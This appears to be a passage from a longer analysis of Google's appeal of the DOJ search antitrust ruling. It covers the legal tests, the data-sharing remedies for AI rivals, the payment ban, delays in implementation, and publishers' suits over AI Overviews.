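Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) gave the company's view that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". Google set out its arguments in May, and the Justice Department and its allied states replied on 28 July with a brief that also argued for a tougher remedy, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026).

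Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for argument as soon as 9 December. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the Justice Department filed the final version of its brief. Appeals courts usually take months to rule after argument, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

An appeals court decides questions of law for itself, but it overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. It also gives the judge wide discretion over remedies, although a significant legal mistake counts as an abuse of that discretion. Each side therefore tries to present its complaint as a legal error.

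| Challenge | How far the appeals court defers to Mehta | What would probably follow if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Google: he used the wrong test for illegal conduct | Not at all | The liability ruling falls, unless the Android contracts can support it alone |
| Google: he defined the search market too narrowly | A great deal, unless he made a legal error | The finding of a search monopoly falls |
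| Google: data sharing and syndication go too far, especially for AI companies | A great deal, unless he made a legal error | Rivals, or only AI companies, lose those rights |
| Justice Department and states: he wrongly refused a payment ban | A great deal, unless he made a legal error | He has to reconsider the ban |

### Did Google win the defaults fairly?

Google's main argument is that Mehta applied the wrong test when he asked whether its contracts "reasonably appear capable of significantly contributing to maintaining Google's monopoly power". In its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), Google objects that a better product or a better price can also meet that test, and that antitrust law encourages both. In Google's view, conduct is illegal only if it distorts competition, for example by interfering with customers' ability to choose a rival's better offer.

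Google denies this, saying Apple and Mozilla each decided to build a browser with one preset search engine and chose Google because it was the best and earned them the most. Apple had judged Microsoft's search engine "inferior" and "horrible at monetizing advertising". Google already handled 80% of US searches by 2009, before any of the conduct in the case.

The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) replies that Google has left out half the test. The D.C. Circuit's test covers conduct "other than competition on the merits" that reasonably appears capable of helping to maintain a monopoly. Mehta applied both halves. He found that Google gave browser makers a share of its advertising revenue on condition that Google was the only preset search engine. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to choose other defaults and still receive its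 share, and Google refused.

Google and the Justice Department disagree about when to judge Apple's choice of Google. Google focuses on the moment Apple signed, when no rival could match its offer. The department argues that Apple preferred Google partly because, in the years before, the contracts had kept rivals away from about half of all US searches and from the data they needed to make a better offer. Mehta's findings support the department on this point, and Google does not argue that the most important of them are clearly wrong.

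Google's better point is that nobody proved Apple or Mozilla would have chosen a rival without the contracts. It relies on a 2008 case in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission had accused Rambus, a memory technology company, of hiding its patents from an industry standards body, but had not shown that the body would otherwise have chosen a different technology.

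The Justice Department responds by citing the same court's 2001 decision against Microsoft. The judges in that case did not require proof of how a product would have developed without the illegal conduct, because they said nobody could confidently reconstruct it. All the court's active judges who were able to take part joined the decision, which binds the three-judge panels that normally hear appeals. The Microsoft decision is closer to Google's case than the Rambus decision is, because it also concerned defaults and contracts that closed off the best ways of reaching users.

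Google also denies that its browser contracts were exclusive, arguing that Apple and Mozilla could still promote other search engines. The Justice Department points out that the court in the Microsoft case condemned contracts even though they left rivals some less effective ways to reach users.

If Google wins on the browser contracts, the department wants the court to uphold the ruling on the Android contracts alone. Google does not dispute that those were exclusive, and they covered at least 19.4% of the market. That would be a weaker basis for the ruling because courts have usually wanted exclusive contracts to cover 40% or 50% of a market in ordinary cases. However, the Microsoft judges said that less could be enough when the company is a monopolist.

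Google still argues that specialised sites such as Expedia should count as competitors in its market. Its argument now is that they compete for the searches that earn money. The Justice Department says Google made a very different argument about the market at trial and cannot change it now.

### Should AI companies get Google's data?

Google argues more narrowly against the orders to share data and supply its search results to competitors. It says a judge needs stronger proof to go beyond banning the illegal contracts, and that Mehta never determined how much better rivals would have done without them. The Justice Department replies that more drastic remedies require stronger evidence, and that these orders are far less drastic than a break-up. It also notes that Google called this standard "the appropriate legal framework" in the advertising-technology case.

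The department also cites a 2025 ruling on Google's app store. In that case, the federal appeals court in San Francisco let competing stores offer the apps in Google's catalogue, even though Google had won some of its advantage lawfully. The ruling does not bind the judges in Washington, who are more likely to be influenced by their own court's 2004 decision upholding an order that made Microsoft disclose technical information.

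Google also repeats its objection that chatbots are outside the markets in which Mehta found a monopoly. It accepts that a remedy can cover products outside a monopolised market if this helps competition within that market. But it argues that chatbots do not help other search engines compete, unlike the products covered in the Microsoft case, which could help rival operating systems.

The Justice Department responds that chatbots such as Microsoft's Copilot may lead people to a search engine, and that chatbots may themselves threaten Google's position. It also argues that Google had already accepted that the remedy could cover AI, because Google proposed applying the ban on exclusive deals to its Gemini products. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can agree not to sign exclusive deals for its chatbot without agreeing to supply rival chatbots with data.

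If Google won only this argument, conventional search engines would keep their rights under the judgment, but OpenAI and similar companies could lose theirs. OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, which might all receive Google's data, filed briefs in the appeal as outside parties. Apple, Samsung, Motorola and Mozilla, which Google pays, also filed briefs.

### The payment ban

The Justice Department and the states challenge only one of Mehta's refusals. They have not appealed against his decision to let Google keep Chrome.

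Their argument depends on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally acquired a large stake in General Motors. The trial judge let du Pont keep the shares but transferred the voting rights to du Pont's own shareholders, because a sale would have meant heavy taxes and falling share prices for innocent investors. The Supreme Court ordered the sale. It said that courts in government antitrust cases must first find a remedy that works, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing among effective remedies.

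According to the Justice Department, Mehta refused to ban the payments because browser and phone makers might suffer, without first deciding whether competition could recover while the payments continued. He had written that the payments would leave "in place the very forces" that made the market resistant to change.

He also left one of his own findings without a remedy. In 2024 he found that the payments gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. That harm does not depend on exclusivity, so a ban on exclusive contracts does not remove it.

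The best argument for Mehta's ruling is that judges have wide discretion over remedies, and the Microsoft court said not every violation justifies the strongest relief available. He also found that the contracts were not the only reason for Google's dominance. A ban might cost companies that had broken no law billions of dollars, and search might not become more competitive. But the du Pont decision is hard to overcome if the appeals judges agree that he never answered the first question. He also relied partly on a private merger case, although the government has broader powers to seek remedies than private plaintiffs do.

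The Justice Department wants the appeals court to send the question of banning Google's default payments back to Mehta, so even a win would not ban them at once. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours strong enforcement, wants the judges to tell Mehta to prohibit the payments. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

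The Justice Department says that chatbots may challenge Google now, but that the chance could pass while Mehta waits to see whether his other orders work. The Open Markets Institute, which supports the enforcers, argues in *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* that competition in search has become more important as Google builds AI into it.

Neither the Justice Department nor Google has asked the appeals court to consider the publisher opt-out that Mehta refused. His refusal will stand if the judges uphold everything or order a payment ban. Travel Lemming, a travel-guide website, filed a brief as an outside party, but the Justice Department's list of those parties includes no newspaper company or publishers' trade body.

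### A judgment that has yet to deliver data

Mehta's judgment took effect on 3 February 2026. Google had asked him to suspend the data-sharing and syndication orders during its appeal, warning among other things that they would make it harder to detect advertising fraud on competitors' sites. The enforcers called the request premature because many steps remained before Google had to share anything, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*.

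On 22 May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to share any data with rivals. Nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for which companies qualified. No rival is known to have received data since.

Much of this work falls to the technical committee. Mehta appointed its first three members on 21 January, according to a status report filed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The committee advises on how often Google must share user data, how many searches a competitor may answer with Google's results, the licence terms and who qualifies. According to a 29 May document from the same court, Google may object to any of the committee's recommendations on what the judgment means or requires, so each of these questions can become a dispute before the judge.

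The first disputes were about what information Google may see. One, described in a 20 May report to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, was whether Google's outside lawyers could read the business plans of companies applying for its data. A plan could show those lawyers where a rival intends to compete with Google, but without it Google would struggle to argue that an applicant doesn't qualify.

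By the summer the parties were negotiating the terms for employing the committee's staff. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed on 30 July, lists three open questions: whether anyone could force the staff to testify, how much of their legal costs Google would cover, and where they could work afterwards. In mid-August the parties told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that they needed two more weeks to discuss the legal costs proposal alone.

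In October, Google told the trial court that the Justice Department and the states were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond what Mehta had in mind when he ruled on remedies, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Google had made a similar complaint about their compliance demands before he signed the judgment.

Some of the delay comes from the order itself, which left many details open and lets Google contest them. The delay helps Google, because the six-year judgment is already running while rivals wait for the data. Rivals in Europe may get Google's search data first, since the European Commission's order has a deadline in January 2027.

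### What Chegg and Penske accuse Google of

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, sued Google in the federal court in Washington in February 2025. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued in the same court that September. In December 2023, before AI Overviews launched, an Arkansas newspaper publisher had brought a proposed class action there over Google's use of news content. No US court appears to have held that using publishers' pages in AI answers breaks antitrust law.

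Chegg and Penske both complain that Google includes publishers in its search results only if they supply material for its AI answers. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, in which a company with power as a buyer or supplier deals with others only if they give it something else as well.

This theory fits publishers' complaint better than anything in the government's case, but it is difficult to prove. Such claims usually rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, and Google can say that it made none with most publishers and only copied pages they had left open. A publisher would answer that letting Googlebot in under Google's published terms is an agreement, even if nobody signed anything.

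Google can also argue that listing and summarising pages are parts of one service. In the Microsoft case, the D.C. Circuit refused to treat the bundling of an operating system with other software as automatically illegal, and required judges to weigh its benefits against its harms. If judges apply this approach to AI answers, Google could cite any benefit to searchers, although Agarwal and Sen found no difference in user satisfaction.

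Another theory is that Google uses AI answers to protect or extend its search monopoly. Chegg argues that Google is protecting its monopoly, since people who get an answer on the results page have less reason to go elsewhere. Penske argues that Google is using its power in search to take over part of the publishing business. Under a 2004 Supreme Court decision, a company that uses its power in one market to gain power in another breaks the law only if it has monopolised the second market or is dangerously close to doing so. Penske would therefore have to define a publishing market and show that Google is close to controlling it. That would be hard to show for entertainment news, which thousands of sites cover.

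The plaintiffs also claim unjust enrichment, a principle under which someone who gains unfairly at another's expense may have to pay the money back. This claim does not require them to define a market. But US copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a complaint about copying, and Google can argue that this is one. A publisher would need to show that Google gained more than a copy, such as material obtained through pressure.

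### How far the 2024 ruling helps them

A company that has fought an issue in court and lost usually can't fight it again when a new plaintiff raises it. Judges may therefore let private plaintiffs use findings from a government case, and a final judgment for the government also counts as initial evidence in later private suits. Publishers could then skip the most expensive part of an antitrust case, proving that Google has a monopoly in general search.

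The ruling helps publishers less than they might hope. Its evidence dates from before AI Overviews, so they would still have to show that Google's monopoly continued after May 2024. Mehta's 2025 findings on chatbots would help them show this. They would also have to prove that Google's treatment of their pages was illegal, a question he did not decide. In his remedies opinion, he wrote that the proposed opt-out bore "no relationship to Google's unlawful acts", which Google will surely quote against publishers.

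Publishers must also show that they suffered the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. Mehta found that the contracts harmed competing search engines and advertisers. Newspapers supply pages to Google and compete with it for readers' attention, but they are neither its advertisers nor rival search engines. If the D.C. Circuit overturns the ruling, private plaintiffs will also have to prove the monopoly themselves.

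### What the publishers lost

Chegg reported that visits from non-subscribers fell 49% between January 2024 and January 2025. Penske says AI Overviews appear on about 20% of the Google searches that link to its sites. It also says its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. Google calls the claims meritless and says AI Overviews create new chances for people to discover websites.

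In May 2023, a year before Google launched AI Overviews, Chegg told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Some students would have left anyway, and a court would have to separate those losses in Chegg's figures from the ones Google caused. Penske's income from shopping links could also have fallen because of changes in ranking or in what people buy.

Even an exact count of the lost clicks might not settle the damages. In the earlier example, each of the ten publishers went from 15 clicks to 9 when the summary appeared, and a publisher that refused on its own got only 8. Each lost six clicks because Google introduced summaries, not because publishers couldn't refuse them. If a court finds only the condition illegal, Google could argue that publishers lost nothing because of it.

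A publisher could reply that the right comparison is with the price Google would have paid for permission. That price might be very low for one of ten similar sites but substantial for a publisher whose material Google can't find elsewhere. Licences that publishers have signed with other AI companies would give the court some evidence of the price.

Google's opt-out makes damages more important to these suits. Site owners in the US have reported seeing the control, which weakens the case for a court order requiring one. But the control does not undo any harm to a site between May 2024 and the day the site received it, and private plaintiffs who win can claim three times their proven losses.
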